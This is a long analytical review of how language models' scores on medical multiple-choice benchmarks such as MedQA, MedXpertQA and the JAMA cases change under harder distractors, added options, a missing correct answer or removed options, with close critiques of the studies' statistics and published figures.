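Yang and colleagues present the graph as an improvement over simply asking a model for distractors because average accuracy was lower with it, but the effect depended on the question bank. The graph-guided distractors were harder for all six models on MedMCQA, NEJM and the *Lancet* questions. On MedQA, the distractors written without the graph were harder for five of the six, by about 2 to 5 points, and on Medbullets the results were mixed. The two methods may also be more similar than they sound, because the printed prompt lets DeepSeek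 V3 ignore the graph's paths and rely on its own knowledge when the paths don't help.

### Why MedXpertQA became easier

DeepSeek V3 scored 21.7% on MedXpertQA with the original options, 30.1% with the graph-guided ones, and 37.6% with the plain model-written ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that language models may not understand such difficult material well enough to write good distractors for it. One could draw the stronger conclusion that options written by experts are harder than any a model writes.

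But experts wrote only some of MedXpertQA's options. Zuo and colleagues had records of how real test-takers had answered most of the questions. They dropped distractors that few people had chosen, kept at least two others, and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the rest. The original distractors are therefore a mix of exam options that had fooled real candidates and model-written options that physicians had checked. Earlier models had also failed to answer the selected questions reliably, and new distractors give a model another chance to answer each one correctly.

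The number of options may explain more of the rise than either of these. Yang and colleagues say they had DeepSeek V3 write as many distractors as a question needs, but in their printed prompt they ask for exactly three. That would leave four options instead of ten and raise the score expected from guessing from 10% to 25%. The weakest model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored close to those levels, with 11.4% on the original questions and 24.2% with the plain model-written distractors, which fits this explanation.

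If the graph-guided version had only four options, it was harder than the original. After correction for guessing, DeepSeek V3's score on the original falls from 21.7% to 13.0%. Its score on the graph-guided version falls from 30.1% to 6.8% if there were four options, or to 22.3% if there were ten. MedXpertQA is therefore weak evidence about which version has the better distractors.

MedXpertQA also distorts the averages. DeepSeek V3's mean fall is 10.1 points across all six banks, but 13.8 without MedXpertQA. Leaving it out also raises the other models' mean falls, from between 10 and 12 points to between 14 and 15, and shrinks the graph's advantage over plain prompting, from 2.1 points to 1.0 for DeepSeek V3. Yang and colleagues name Gemini 2.5 Flash as the most robust model, with the smallest fall in points. Their table shows that DeepSeek V3 lost slightly less (10.1 points against 10.4),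 although Gemini 2.5 Flash did have the smallest relative fall. These differences are too small for any model in the group to stand out as robust.

### Are the new distractors really wrong?

A harder version of a question is fair only if the keyed answer is still the best one. Yang and colleagues report no clinician review of the new distractors in the main text or appendix, and the only check that the distractors were wrong came from the model that generated them.

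The most tempting distractors are also the most likely to be correct by accident. In *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation* (2025), a study of fill-in-the-gap questions outside medicine, human participants judged 8.6% of the deliberately hard distractors invalid, compared with 1.6% of the original ones and 0.2% of the deliberately easy ones.

Medical studies that had physicians check the distractors have found low error rates, though these studies also built their distractors more carefully. *RxEval* (2026), a test of whether models choose the right medication for a patient, builds its distractors from faulty reasoning. A model first explains why the correct drug suits the patient. It then ignores one clinical observation, or changes what that observation implies, and prescribes a drug on that basis. An automatic check keeps only the distractors that specific evidence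 in the patient's record rules out. A physician reviewed 95 of the remaining distractors and judged 92 clearly inappropriate, three debatable and none appropriate.

Physicians found more problems when they reviewed MedXpertQA's 4,683 reworded questions. Zuo and colleagues removed 223 at this stage and report that the reviewers corrected most of the questions they flagged instead of deleting them, so the physicians must have flagged more than 446, or over 9%. Some of those faults will have been in the original questions, but the figure shows that even material from professional exams can need many corrections.

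The effect of such error rates on the scores can be roughly estimated. Suppose a share *q* of the altered items have a distractor as defensible as the keyed answer, and that on these items a model that would have answered correctly now picks the keyed answer only half the time. A model with original accuracy *a* then loses *qa*/2. DeepSeek V3 scored 85% on the original MedQA and 15 points less on the altered version, so faulty distractors could explain the entire loss only if about 35% of the items had one.

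That is well above any rate in these studies, but smaller rates still matter because each item has several new distractors. If 3.2% of distractors were defensible, as in *RxEval* when the debatable ones are counted, about 9% of items with three new distractors would have at least one, and DeepSeek V3 would lose 4 points. At the 8.6% rate for fill-in-the-gap questions, 24% of items would be affected and the loss would be 10 points, two-thirds of the fall Yang and colleagues measured. Both estimates assume that errors are independent, and neither rate comes from distractors like the ones Yang and colleagues tested. Part of the fall is probably real, but nobody can say how much until clinicians have read a sample of the new options.

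### Smaller edits and easier distractors

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, made much smaller edits and did more checks. They examined six sets of medical questions with images, none of them from MedQA despite the paper's name, and looked for wording that gives the answer away. The sets included the image versions of MedXpertQA and the JAMA cases. A correct option may be longer and more specific than the rest, for example, or a distractor may look implausible because it contains "always" or "never". GPT-5.4 proposed small edits that removed the clue and left the question, the image and the keyed answer unchanged. The team gave both versions of each item to 17 model configurations, 20 times each.

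Removing clues from the length of the answer options lowered accuracy by 6.6 points across 306 items. Removing absolute wording such as "always" lowered it by 3.5 points across 101 items, and removing clues from wording about places and directions lowered it by 4.8 points across another 101. Reviewers judged 142 of a sample of 150 edits medically valid. If 5.3% of all edits were invalid, as in the sample, and every one turned a correct answer into a wrong one, they would account for 5.3 of the 6.6 points.

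Wang and colleagues also found that, on the items with a length clue, models chose the edited distractors 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often. The models moved to the options that had become more attractive, whereas mere confusion should have spread errors over all the wrong options. Accuracy fell less than it did on MedQA, as one would expect when only the wording changes and the medical content stays the same, although the questions and models also differ.

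If tempting wrong answers lower accuracy, irrelevant ones should raise it. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes a test in which researchers replaced one to four of the wrong answers in image questions with options from unrelated questions. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9% when all four were replaced. The images and questions stayed the same, so the gain of about 25 points came from the change in wrong answers alone.

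The result reversed when the researchers withheld the image. GPT-5 then scored 37.7% with the original distractors and 20.0%, exactly chance level, with four irrelevant ones. This is probably because many of these questions make little sense without their image, so the original distractors were the model's best clue to what the question was about. If the distractors are four related lung diseases, for instance, the image is probably a chest scan.

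### Do newer models write better distractors?

The models that Yang and colleagues tested are now old. DeepSeek V3 scored 85.0% on the original MedQA options, while Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 94.4% for its successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the newer model also lost 14 or 15 points to graph-guided distractors, it would score about 80%. This estimate extrapolates beyond the range of the six models tested, and a model with more medical knowledge may well lose fewer points. But newer models can also write the distractors, and several later studies provide evidence of how well they do it.

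Models seem able to write distractors that tempt other models. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a study of social reasoning about young children, includes questions with one distractor written by a human expert and two written by the model Qwen3-VL-32B. If all three were equally tempting, the human one would draw a third of the errors. It drew 22.1%, while each of the generated ones drew about 39%. The human share was almost the same, 22.9%, among models from outside the Qwen family, so a weakness shared by the Qwen models does not fully explain the difference. The comparison does not establish that every generated option was wrong.

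*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) offers a possible explanation. When several models wrote distractors for the same questions, their distractors resembled one another and mostly differed from the human-written ones. If models tend to produce the same wrong answers, a distractor written by one will probably tempt the others too, but it may not tempt doctors as much. A harder variant written by a model may therefore overstate how hard the questions would be for people, and Yang and colleagues give no human scores on theirs.

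In *Leveraging large language models to generate multiple-choice questions for epilepsy education*, specialists rated complete questions written by seven recent models, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 and Claude 5. The median ratings were 4 or 5 for clarity but only 2 or 3 for distractor quality. An earlier systematic review of studies in health education, *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, found no significant difference between GPT-4's distractors and those of human writers. However, it rated the certainty of that evidence as very low, and only four studies had measured distractor quality.

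A weak distractor in an expert's eyes may be too easy or may be partly correct, and an accuracy score can't tell these faults apart in the way one would want. The first raises accuracy and the second lowers it, so a set with many ambiguous items can look like a successful hard test. *KNIGHT* (2026), another system that uses a knowledge graph to write questions, comes with a warning about this. Its developers measured how evenly a small Llama model spread its probability over the four options, using entropy:

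*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of option *i*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when it finds all the options equally likely. With plain prompting, entropy was close to zero and the model answered every question correctly. Adding retrieved text and the graph raised entropy and lowered accuracy. But the developers caution that misleading distractors can also leave an item with more than one correct answer, which raises entropy just as a good distractor does. They used human audits to look for such items.

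Tempting distractors can also be used to train models. Yang and colleagues planned to try this, and Guo and colleagues have since done it with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on questions and receives a reward for each correct answer. Guo and colleagues measured a distractor's strength as the share of a model's wrong answers that it accounted for. They cut general exam questions down to two options, the correct answer and one distractor, and trained small models on them. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% on a ten-option test after training with the weakest distractors, 46.7% with random ones and 47.0% with the strongest, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the very weak ones.

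The team also had models rewrite distractors repeatedly to prevent answering by elimination. Training on the new options instead of the originals raised average accuracy on four medical test sets from 39.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2-7B and from 48.6% to 51.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training therefore seems able to reduce part of the weakness that tempting distractors expose. However, the gain is small, and both models are far weaker than those at the top of the MedQA table.

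## What happens when options are added or the right answer is missing?

Accuracy falls when options are added, and it falls much further when the right answer is missing. The changes described so far all left the correct answer on the list, so a model could still find it by picking the most plausible option. If researchers replace the correct answer with "None of the other answers", that strategy leads to a wrong choice. The model has to decide that every medical option is wrong.

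*None of the Others* (Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) proposed this substitution as a general way to separate reasoning from memorised answers, since a model can't score by recognising a familiar answer that has been removed. After correction for guessing, older and smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, had many negative scores, which means they did worse than random choice. Later tests of medical questions, such as ReMedQA and a study of Polish exams, use the same substitution.

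### "None of the other answers" in MedQA

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to 100 MedQA items. One item describes a newborn whose foot turns inwards, a condition that usually corrects itself, and the keyed answer is "Reassurance". The altered version replaces this with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked all the altered items and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct in 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, then answered both versions of those 68 items.

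| Model | Correct, original | Correct, altered | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (92.7%) | 57 (83.8%) | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 (95.6%) | 54 (79.4%) | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88.2%) | 42 (61.8%) | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (92.7%) | 40 (58.8%) | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o | 58 (85.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (80.9%) | 29 (42.7%) | 38.2 |

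Llama 3.3 70B gave 39 wrong answers on the altered items, up from 13 on the originals. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the cases would have kept its accuracy, because the medicine is the same in both versions. They take the drops as a sign that the models match patterns.

The test can't fully support that conclusion, because a model might have the medical knowledge but still tend to pick a specific answer over "None of the other answers." The test also has no items on which that option is wrong, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. No doctors took the altered items, and people may also find such options hard.

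### Errors in the published figures

The table above gives two possible names for each of the middle three models because the paper numbers them inconsistently. Its methods section lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as model 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash as model 4 and GPT-4o as model 5. In the paper's text, models 3, 4 and 5 lose 23, 25 and 18 correct answers, but in its table they lose 18, 23 and 25. The paper's table is ordered from the smallest loss to the largest, so someone probably sorted the rows and renumbered the models. If so, the text is right and GPT-4o lost 18 correct answers.

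News reports followed the paper's text. Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, reports falls of over 25% for GPT-4o and over 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* mistakes the falls for totals and reports that DeepSeek got six questions wrong. DeepSeek-R1 missed 11 of the altered questions, six more than in the original version. Bedi and colleagues cause some confusion by calling the falls "relative" when they are in percentage points. The relative falls range from 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1 to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B.

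The team probably calculated the 95% confidence intervals on an earlier set of 74 items and didn't update them for the final 68. The published interval for DeepSeek-R1's fall in accuracy runs from 2.70 to 18.92 points, which is 2/74 to 14/74, and every other bound in the table is also a whole number of seventy-fourths. With 68 items, a fall can only be a whole number of sixty-eighths. If none of DeepSeek-R1's answers went from wrong to right, its interval on 68 items would be about 2 to 16 points.

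Bedi and colleagues report that even the two reasoning models got significantly worse, and for DeepSeek-R1 that depends on a detail they don't give. They used McNemar's test, which ignores every item that a model got right both times or wrong both times. Suppose that *b* answers went from right to wrong and a smaller number, *c*, went from wrong to right. If the alteration made no difference, each switch would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven:

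*p* = 2 × [C(*b*+*c*, 0) + C(*b*+*c*, 1) + … + C(*b*+*c*, *c*)] / 2^(*b*+*c*),

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

DeepSeek-R1 had six fewer correct answers on the altered items. If six answers switched to wrong and none to right, *p* is 2/64, or 0.03. If seven switched to wrong and one to right, the fall is still six, but *p* is 18/256, or 0.07. DeepSeek-R1 had missed five of the original items, so a single lucky guess among those would make the result non-significant. The other five falls are significant however many answers switched to right. For o3-mini, which had missed only three of the original items, the highest possible *p* is 0.013, with 14 answers switching to wrong and three to right.

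The journal appears not to have published a correction. The errors don't change the main result that most of these models did far worse on the altered items. But the sample was only 68 questions from one exam, which Bedi told Dolan doesn't give the full picture.

Bedi and colleagues don't explain why the clinician didn't accept the 32 items, but a likely reason is that another option became acceptable once the keyed answer was gone. Many MedQA items ask for the most appropriate next step, and the second-best step may be reasonable if the best one isn't offered. Other studies that make this substitution without a clinician's review may mark many defensible answers as wrong.

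### Adding options while the right answer stays

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy falls with each extra option. They cut each item down to the keyed answer and one of its original distractors, chosen at random, then made versions with two, three and (for MedQA) four distractors. They tested 15 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on 1,200 items each from MedQA, MedMCQA and the JAMA cases, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on 400 from each. In the main runs, the models had to answer directly with a single token.

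The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the rows marked "rejects", "None of the Above" replaces the keyed answer, and the figure is how often the models chose it.

| | 1 distractor | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 17-model average, finds the answer | 76.6 | 67.5 | 62.0 | 57.4 |
| MedQA, 17-model average, rejects | 64.8 | 47.7 | 38.4 | 30.0 |
| MedQA, GPT-5.2, finds the answer | 95.5 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 |
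| MedQA, GPT-5.2, rejects | 92.0 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 65.0 |
| JAMA, 17-model average, finds the answer | 71.1 | 59.3 | 52.5 | – |
| JAMA, 17-model average, rejects | 55.8 | 36.8 | 26.0 | – |
| JAMA, GPT-5.2, finds the answer | 90.0 | 83.8 | 78.5 | – |
| JAMA, GPT-5.2, rejects | 83.8 | 63.0 | 50.7 | – |

On MedQA, the models' average accuracy dropped by 19 points when the number of distractors rose from one to four. Most of this drop occurred because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more options. Guo, Yan and colleagues conclude that models have increasing difficulty as options are added, but after correction for guessing, the average fell only from 53% to 47%. GPT-5.2's results on the JAMA cases are better evidence of such difficulty, because its corrected score fell from 80% to 71%, nearly as large a drop as in its raw score.

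Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, added new distractors instead of restoring old ones. They used automated red-teaming, in which one model keeps altering a question to make another model fail. In one type of alteration, OpenAI's o3 added plausible distractors to MedQA items, increasing the number of options from four or five to eight or nine. Two physicians reviewed 100 of these longer items and judged 86 valid. The 14% fault rate was higher than for the other alterations they reviewed.

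This study's main result is that 94% of answers that had been correct became wrong, but this figure does not measure the effect of adding options. The attacking model had up to five rounds and could combine six kinds of alteration, and one wrong answer in any round counted as a failure. If each round succeeded only 40% of the time, independently of the others, five rounds would produce a failure on 92% of the questions. The text gives an average for only one alteration, turning a question around (for example, by asking which drug is *not* the best choice), which made 60% of answers wrong. That was the most effective alteration, so adding options must have made fewer answers wrong.

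Before any of these attacks, Pan and colleagues also told the models that more than one option could be correct, although MedQA items have only one keyed answer. This instruction alone lowered the median score of 16 models from 86% to 80%. Four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) stayed above 90%, but Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 each dropped by more than 35 points. The instruction stayed in the prompt for all the later tests, and it probably made extra distractors more harmful, because a model could choose a distractor as well as the keyed answer.

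In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) added options without writing new ones. They took several questions on related material, put all their options in one list, and asked the model to match each question to its answer. On the image questions of MedXpertQA, they grouped questions in threes by body system, which gave 15 options instead of five. Accuracy fell for all nine models, and the best, Qwen3.5 27B, dropped from 42.9% to 34.9%. After correction for guessing, however, that model scored 29% with five options and 30% with 15, so fewer lucky guesses could account for its whole drop.

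### Rejecting the whole list

Guo, Yan and colleagues define a model's "humility deficit" as the difference between how often it finds the right answer and how often it rejects a list of wrong ones. With three distractors, GPT-5.2's deficit was 18 points on MedQA and 28 on the JAMA cases, where it chose a wrong option about half the time. GPT-4o's deficit on the JAMA cases was 39 points. Some models, including all four sizes of Gemma 3, chose "None of the Above" less often than random guessing would.

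These figures may understate what GPT-5.2 can do. The team used the chat version of the model and required a one-token answer, and the paper doesn't report the reasoning effort setting. In separate runs, the team asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Across the 17 models, this raised the rejection rate by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases, while average accuracy hardly changed.

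Some results from the reasoning runs look wrong, though. GPT-5.2's accuracy on four-option MedQA items fell by 11.5 points, to about 81%, although Vals AI measured 94.1% for the same model. Qwen3 8B lost 30 points on the same items, while the smaller Qwen3 4B gained 9. The team reports almost no unreadable replies, but a program can also misread a reply, and that kind of error is more likely than such a large loss of medical skill.

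Guo, Yan and colleagues also conclude that the humility deficit gets worse as models grow. On the JAMA cases, it rises from 23 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 39 for the largest, but it stays between 23 and 26 among the Qwen3 models. The deficit also can't be large for a model that rarely finds the right answer. In their discussion, they write that GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy and the lowest abstention rate of all the models. Their table contradicts this, because GPT-5.2 rejected wrong options in the JAMA cases more often than any other model.

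Rejection rates fell faster than accuracy as the list of options grew, and Guo, Yan and colleagues interpret this as models increasingly avoiding abstention. But a longer list also gives a model more chances to accept a wrong option, which accounts for much of the fall. GPT-5.2 rejected a single wrong option in 83.8% of the JAMA cases. If it judged each of three options independently at that rate, it would reject all three in 0.838³, or 59%, of cases. It actually rejected all three in 50.7%, so this calculation leaves only about 8 points of the 33-point fall unexplained.

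Faulty items could explain much of GPT-5.2's result on MedQA. CLEAR makes the substitution automatically, and the paper doesn't describe a clinician checking the altered items. Suppose 32% of MedQA items, the share Bedi's clinician did not accept, have one other option that becomes defensible when the keyed answer is removed. A perfect model would then reject the list 92%, 84%, 76% and 68% of the time with one, two, three and four randomly drawn distractors. GPT-5.2's rates were 92%, 80%, 74% and 65%. The close match may be partly luck, since the 32% comes from one clinician and 100 items. Faulty items also can't explain the far lower rates of most other models.

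A high rejection rate is not good evidence of knowledge either. When the right answer was missing from MedQA items with three distractors, Llama 3.1 8B chose "None of the Above" 78% of the time, more often than GPT-5.2. Yet it chose the right answer only 62% of the time when that was present. It may favour "None of the Above" whether or not the right answer is there. To detect such a preference, researchers have to offer the option alongside the right answer, which CLEAR does not do.

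### The wording of the way out

GPT-5.2 rejected the wrong options in about 50% of the JAMA cases when the alternative was "None of the Above", in 25% when it was "I don't know", and in 20% when it was "I need assistance". Most of the other models showed the same order. Guo, Yan and colleagues suggest that training from human feedback, which rewards helpful-sounding replies, makes models less likely to express doubt, but they did not test this explanation.

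The wording also affects whether choosing the option is truthful. A model that recognises the disease and sees that it isn't listed can truthfully choose "None of the Above", but "I don't know" would be false. The lower rates are therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem. They would still matter in practice, because an unnecessary "I don't know" is usually safer for a patient than a wrong diagnosis.

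The team then offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together, again with the right answer missing, and told the models to choose "I don't know" if they were unsure. On average, the models chose it for only 5% of the JAMA cases and picked a wrong medical option for 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases on all three question banks. Since it often chose wrongly, it must have failed either to recognise its uncertainty or to report it.

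According to the paper's abstract, merely including "I don't know" as an option increases wrong choices, but this was true of only some models. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, the option raised its rate of wrong choices by 3 points on the JAMA cases and lowered it by 2 points on MedQA, changes small enough to be noise in a sample of 400. When it reasoned step by step, the rate fell by 6 points on JAMA and rose by 7 on MedQA.

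### Newer models

In October 2026, Du, Zhao and colleagues made the same substitution on 2,382 items for *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026). Of these, 252 came from MedQA and 130 from MedXpertQA. The rest came from two sets based on hospital records, in one of which the model chooses among appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis and pancreatitis. All the models, including Jev, a commercial model built to score options directly, had to answer without reasoning first. Each figure below is an average that weights the four sets equally.

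| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with "none of the above" | The same, on items first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.3% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 78.6% | 68.4% | 72.8% |
| Jev-1.14 | 77.7% | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| Baichuan M3 | 72.1% | 51.1% | 54.8% |

Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models in the study. The drops in the table range from 10 to 21 points and are smaller than most in Bedi's test, even though these models could not reason before answering. The hospital-record items may partly explain this, since a scan showing an inflamed appendix makes the other three diagnoses easy to reject.

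Du and colleagues also report that 22.0% of Gemma 4 31B's answers changed between right and wrong, with a net fall in accuracy of 16.4 points. So about 19% must have gone from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. Random variation between runs would produce a much more even split.

In a separate test, the team kept the right answer and added an option to abstain. Gemma 4 31B abstained on 4.2% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was only 0.6 points higher than its original accuracy on all of them. For Qwen3.8 27B, the figures were 2.3% and 1.3 points. An option to abstain is little use as a safeguard if a model doesn't recognise which of its answers are doubtful.

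In the study that used the pooled lists, researchers also removed the correct answer from some questions and told the models that some questions might not have one. On MedXpertQA's image questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash still answered 54% of the questions whose correct answer had been removed, and nine open-weight models answered 96% to 100% of them. All of these models answered with little or no reasoning.

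Much of this depends on the format. On a reading test outside medicine, Eltahir and colleagues compared the pooled list with ordinary questions that had "none of these" printed as an option. With that option, the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3 32B answered fell from 99% to 52%, but the share of answerable questions it rejected rose from zero to 11%. Ten of the 11 models rejected more answerable questions in this format. Neither Bedi's test nor CLEAR measures these wrong rejections.

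Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, let models reason before answering, but most of their questions were on mathematics. They first removed questions on which another option might be acceptable, then deleted the right answer from 1,118 questions. They told the models that they would lose a point for a wrong choice and nothing for abstaining. The table gives the share of wrong choices on questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test, so the errors are unlikely to come from not knowing the answer.

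| Model | Original accuracy | Wrong choices, prompt warns that no option may be valid | Wrong choices, prompt gives only the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 12.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 45.5% | 75.7% |

Telling Gemini 3 Flash that the list might contain no valid option cut its wrong choices by more than two-thirds. The model and the questions were the same, so the difference can't come from mathematical knowledge. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points had almost no effect. Part of the fall in accuracy on such tests therefore comes from models answering as if the list always contains a correct option, and a clear instruction prevents some of it.

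The warning didn't prevent all of these errors, and models may need it more outside mathematics. Kim and Jung also tested GPT-5-mini on 340 questions from MMLU, the general test that supplies one of the medical question banks. With the same warning, it chose a wrong option on 42% of the questions it had always answered correctly before the correct option was deleted. These questions have only three options left, compared with up to nine in the mathematics set, so a longer list can't explain the difference. Kim and Jung caution that the two sets differ in other ways, and they tested only two models on the second. They dropped 60 of the original 400 MMLU questions as possibly ambiguous, but some of the rest may still have a second defensible answer.

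## What happens when the options are removed or the format is changed?

Accuracy usually falls when models have to produce an answer instead of choosing one, but the reported drop ranges from almost nothing to 40 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers grade the answers.

*It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduced FreeMedQA, a set of free-response medical questions that each have a multiple-choice version. A language model graded the free responses, because a program that looks for exact wording would miss most of the ways to phrase a correct answer. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored 39 points lower on average without the options. People scored 22 points lower, so only the other 17 points of the models' drop could reflect a weakness specific to language models. Part of any such drop comes from losing the chance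 to guess the right option.

### Hedged answers and missing options

In *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)*, Casals-Farre, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 in June 2023 on 191 questions from the exam's mock papers, with and without the five options, and had people grade the answers. Without the options, accuracy fell from 90% to 73% on the 130 questions that take a single step. On the 61 that take several steps, such as working out a diagnosis and then choosing a treatment, it fell from 84% to 57%. The second fall is larger, but with only 61 questions the difference between the two falls could be due to chance.

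The graders sorted the answers into three groups: accurate, incorrect and "indeterminate", which meant that GPT-4 gave the correct answer among several alternatives. Without options, GPT-4 answered 51% of the questions about managing a patient's condition accurately and 16% incorrectly, and the other 33% were indeterminate. A list of treatments is less useful than a firm recommendation, but if it includes the right one, it isn't evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. On diagnosis questions, where naming one condition is usually enough, GPT-4 scored 84% without options and 91% with them.

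Seeing the options also sometimes led GPT-4 to a wrong answer. It answered eight questions correctly only when the options were hidden. The totals imply that it answered another 46 correctly only when they were shown.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested newer models with and without answer options, using their 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and Medbullets. Without the options, average accuracy across 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. GPT-5.6 Luna did best without options. Its published cost per correct answer implies a score of about 66%, down from about 90%.

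If the models knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, they would score 63% with four options, so lucky guesses would explain about 12 points of the 31-point fall. Guessing also makes the gap between two models' scores a quarter smaller than the gap in their knowledge. The larger model from each developer led the smaller one by 13.4 points without options and by 10.1 with them, which is almost exactly three-quarters as much. The match may be partly coincidence, since guessing doesn't explain the whole fall, but a hospital comparing small models with large ones should expect multiple-choice scores to understate how far the small ones are behind.

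Some exam questions make no sense without their options, such as a MedMCQA item that asks only for "the true statement" about a certain milk tooth. When another team checked which questions could stand alone, it kept about 3,000 of MedMCQA's 4,183 validation items and all but 14 of MedQA's 1,273 test items. If the same share of Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedMCQA questions can't stand alone, those questions could account for up to 8 points of the 31-point drop in accuracy. They can't be the main cause, because accuracy also fell by roughly 28 points on Medbullets, which consists of patient cases.

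The models also seem to have reasoned less without the options. Including the prompt, Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and about 530 without them. The longer multiple-choice prompt can't explain that gap, because Llama 3.1 8B used only about 1,700 tokens for the prompt and answer together. Without options, MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens per question, enough for the question and a short answer but little else. For some models, the fall in accuracy probably comes from losing both the options and the step-by-step reasoning, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

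### Seven versions of each question

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on seven versions of each question to see whether they give the same answer when only the format changes. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU. The team also checked which questions could stand alone without their options. For the version without options, GPT-4.1 reworded the final sentence and left the patient case unchanged.

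The table gives results for three of the models in per cent, averaged over the three question banks.

| Version | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 90.6 | 82.4 | 64.6 |
| Keyed answer always placed at D | 90.1 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| No letters in front of the options | 89.3 | 81.1 | 60.1 |
| Roman numerals instead of letters | 80.8 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Model must pick the three wrong options | 90.1 | 73.8 | 40.7 |
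| "None of the provided options" replaces the keyed answer | 64.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| No options | 85.8 | 79.9 | 69.9 |
| *Average of the seven* | 84.4 | 75.2 | 52.1 |
| *Right in all seven (ReAcc)* | 58.0 | 35.8 | 3.3 |
| *Same answer in all seven (ReCon)* | 62.8 | 39.8 | 6.2 |

The last two rows are the study's own measures. ReAcc is the share of items a model answers correctly in every version, and ReCon is the share it answers the same way in every version, right or wrong. The difference between them is the share of items on which the model gives the same wrong answer all seven times, which is 4.8% for GPT-5-mini.

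A drop from 84.4% to 58.0% sounds alarming, but a model has seven chances to fail each item. If *a*₁ to *a*₇ are the accuracies on the seven versions and errors fall independently, then

ReAcc = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*₇,

which comes to about 30% for GPT-5-mini. ReAcc also can't exceed the lowest of the seven accuracies, and that is 64.1%. GPT-5-mini's 58.0% is close to this ceiling, so its errors cluster heavily on certain items. About nine in ten of the items that it answered correctly with "None of the provided options" were also correct in the other six versions.

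The ceiling also shows that the 58.0% mostly reflects performance on the version without a correct medical option. Earlier tests by Bedi and colleagues and by Guo, Yan and colleagues had already found that substitution hard for models. Moving the keyed answer to D and removing the letters each lowered GPT-5-mini's score by about a point.

Cocchieri and colleagues found that when a model changed its answer in only one of the seven versions, it was usually the "None" version, the one that asks for the wrong options, or the one without options. They also describe Roman numerals as often the most stable format. Their accuracy figures for OpenAI's models don't fit this. GPT-5-mini lost almost no accuracy when it had to pick the wrong options but lost 10 points with Roman numerals, and OpenAI's two open-weight models show the same pattern. The two rows may be swapped for these models. If so, GPT-5-mini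 handles Roman numerals well and has some trouble picking the wrong options, as the other models do.

Medical tuning did not generally make models more consistent. MediPhi, which Microsoft built on its small model Phi-3.5-mini, gave the same answer in all seven versions on 15.8% of items, compared with 20.0% for Phi-3.5-mini. The figure for MedGemma 4B was 6.2%, compared with 9.2% for Gemma 3 4B. Only Med42, a tuned version of Llama 3 8B, was more consistent than its base model, at 19.2% compared with 17.3%.

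These results also depend on the "None" version. When Cocchieri and colleagues left it out, the medically tuned models did better than their base models. The team suggests that medical training teaches a model to assume a correct answer is always on the list. MedGemma 4B's 5.9% on the "None" version is consistent with this explanation, but the team didn't test it directly.

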